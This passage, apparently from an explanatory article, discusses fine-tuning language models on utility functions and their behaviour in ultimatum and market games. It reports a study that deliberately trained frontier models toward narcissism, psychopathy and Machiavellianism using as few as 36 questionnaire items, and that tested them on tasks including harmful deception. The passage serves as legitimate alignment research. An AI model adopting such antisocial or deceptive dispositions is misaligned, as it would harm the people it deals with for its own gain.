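Here $\pi$ is the player's expected payoff, $x$ its strategy, $\hat y$ the strategy it expects from others, and $\kappa$ the weight on the moral question.

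Accepting 15 points is the better choice under both utility functions. A selfish responder prefers 15 points to 10. For the moral responder, an unequal split that everyone accepts gives each player an average of 50 points across the two roles, while universal rejection gives 10. Neither function includes envy or a wish for revenge, so fully successful training on either would remove GPT-4o's rejections. Lu and colleagues report that both trained versions followed their intended preferences more consistently than the original model in the prisoner's dilemma, trust and ultimatum games.

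Even so, a model may not learn the utility function used to train it. In a simulated market with two sellers, a prompt that stressed competition led the "moral" version to set prices well below the competitive equilibrium. A seller who considered what would happen if both firms acted alike should set higher prices, because both would profit. The training may instead have taught a broader idea of good conduct that includes treating customers generously.

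In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained frontier language models towards antisocial traits by fine-tuning them on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Fine-tuning on as few as 36 items shifted the models' behaviour, including on tasks outside the training material.

Lulla and colleagues gave 318 people tasks covering gambling, moral dilemmas, an attack-and-defence game and deception, and tested the models on a subset of these. None of the tasks measured costly punishment. In the deception task, a harmful lie raises the liar's own payoff, so the task can reveal selfishness but not a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to hurt someone. The closest link to spite is a questionnaire trait called affective dissonance, which includes taking pleasure in other people's pain. The researchers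 found that it connected the three dark traits in people. It is still unknown whether a model trained on such items would give up points to harm a fair partner.

Researchers could test how ordinary post-training affects punishment by using the public checkpoints from Liu and colleagues' study. They could offer each model unfair splits and a chance to pay to punish a cheat, at several prices and with the options in both orders. Including fair partners would identify base models that merely favour one option, because those models would punish fair partners as readily as cheats.
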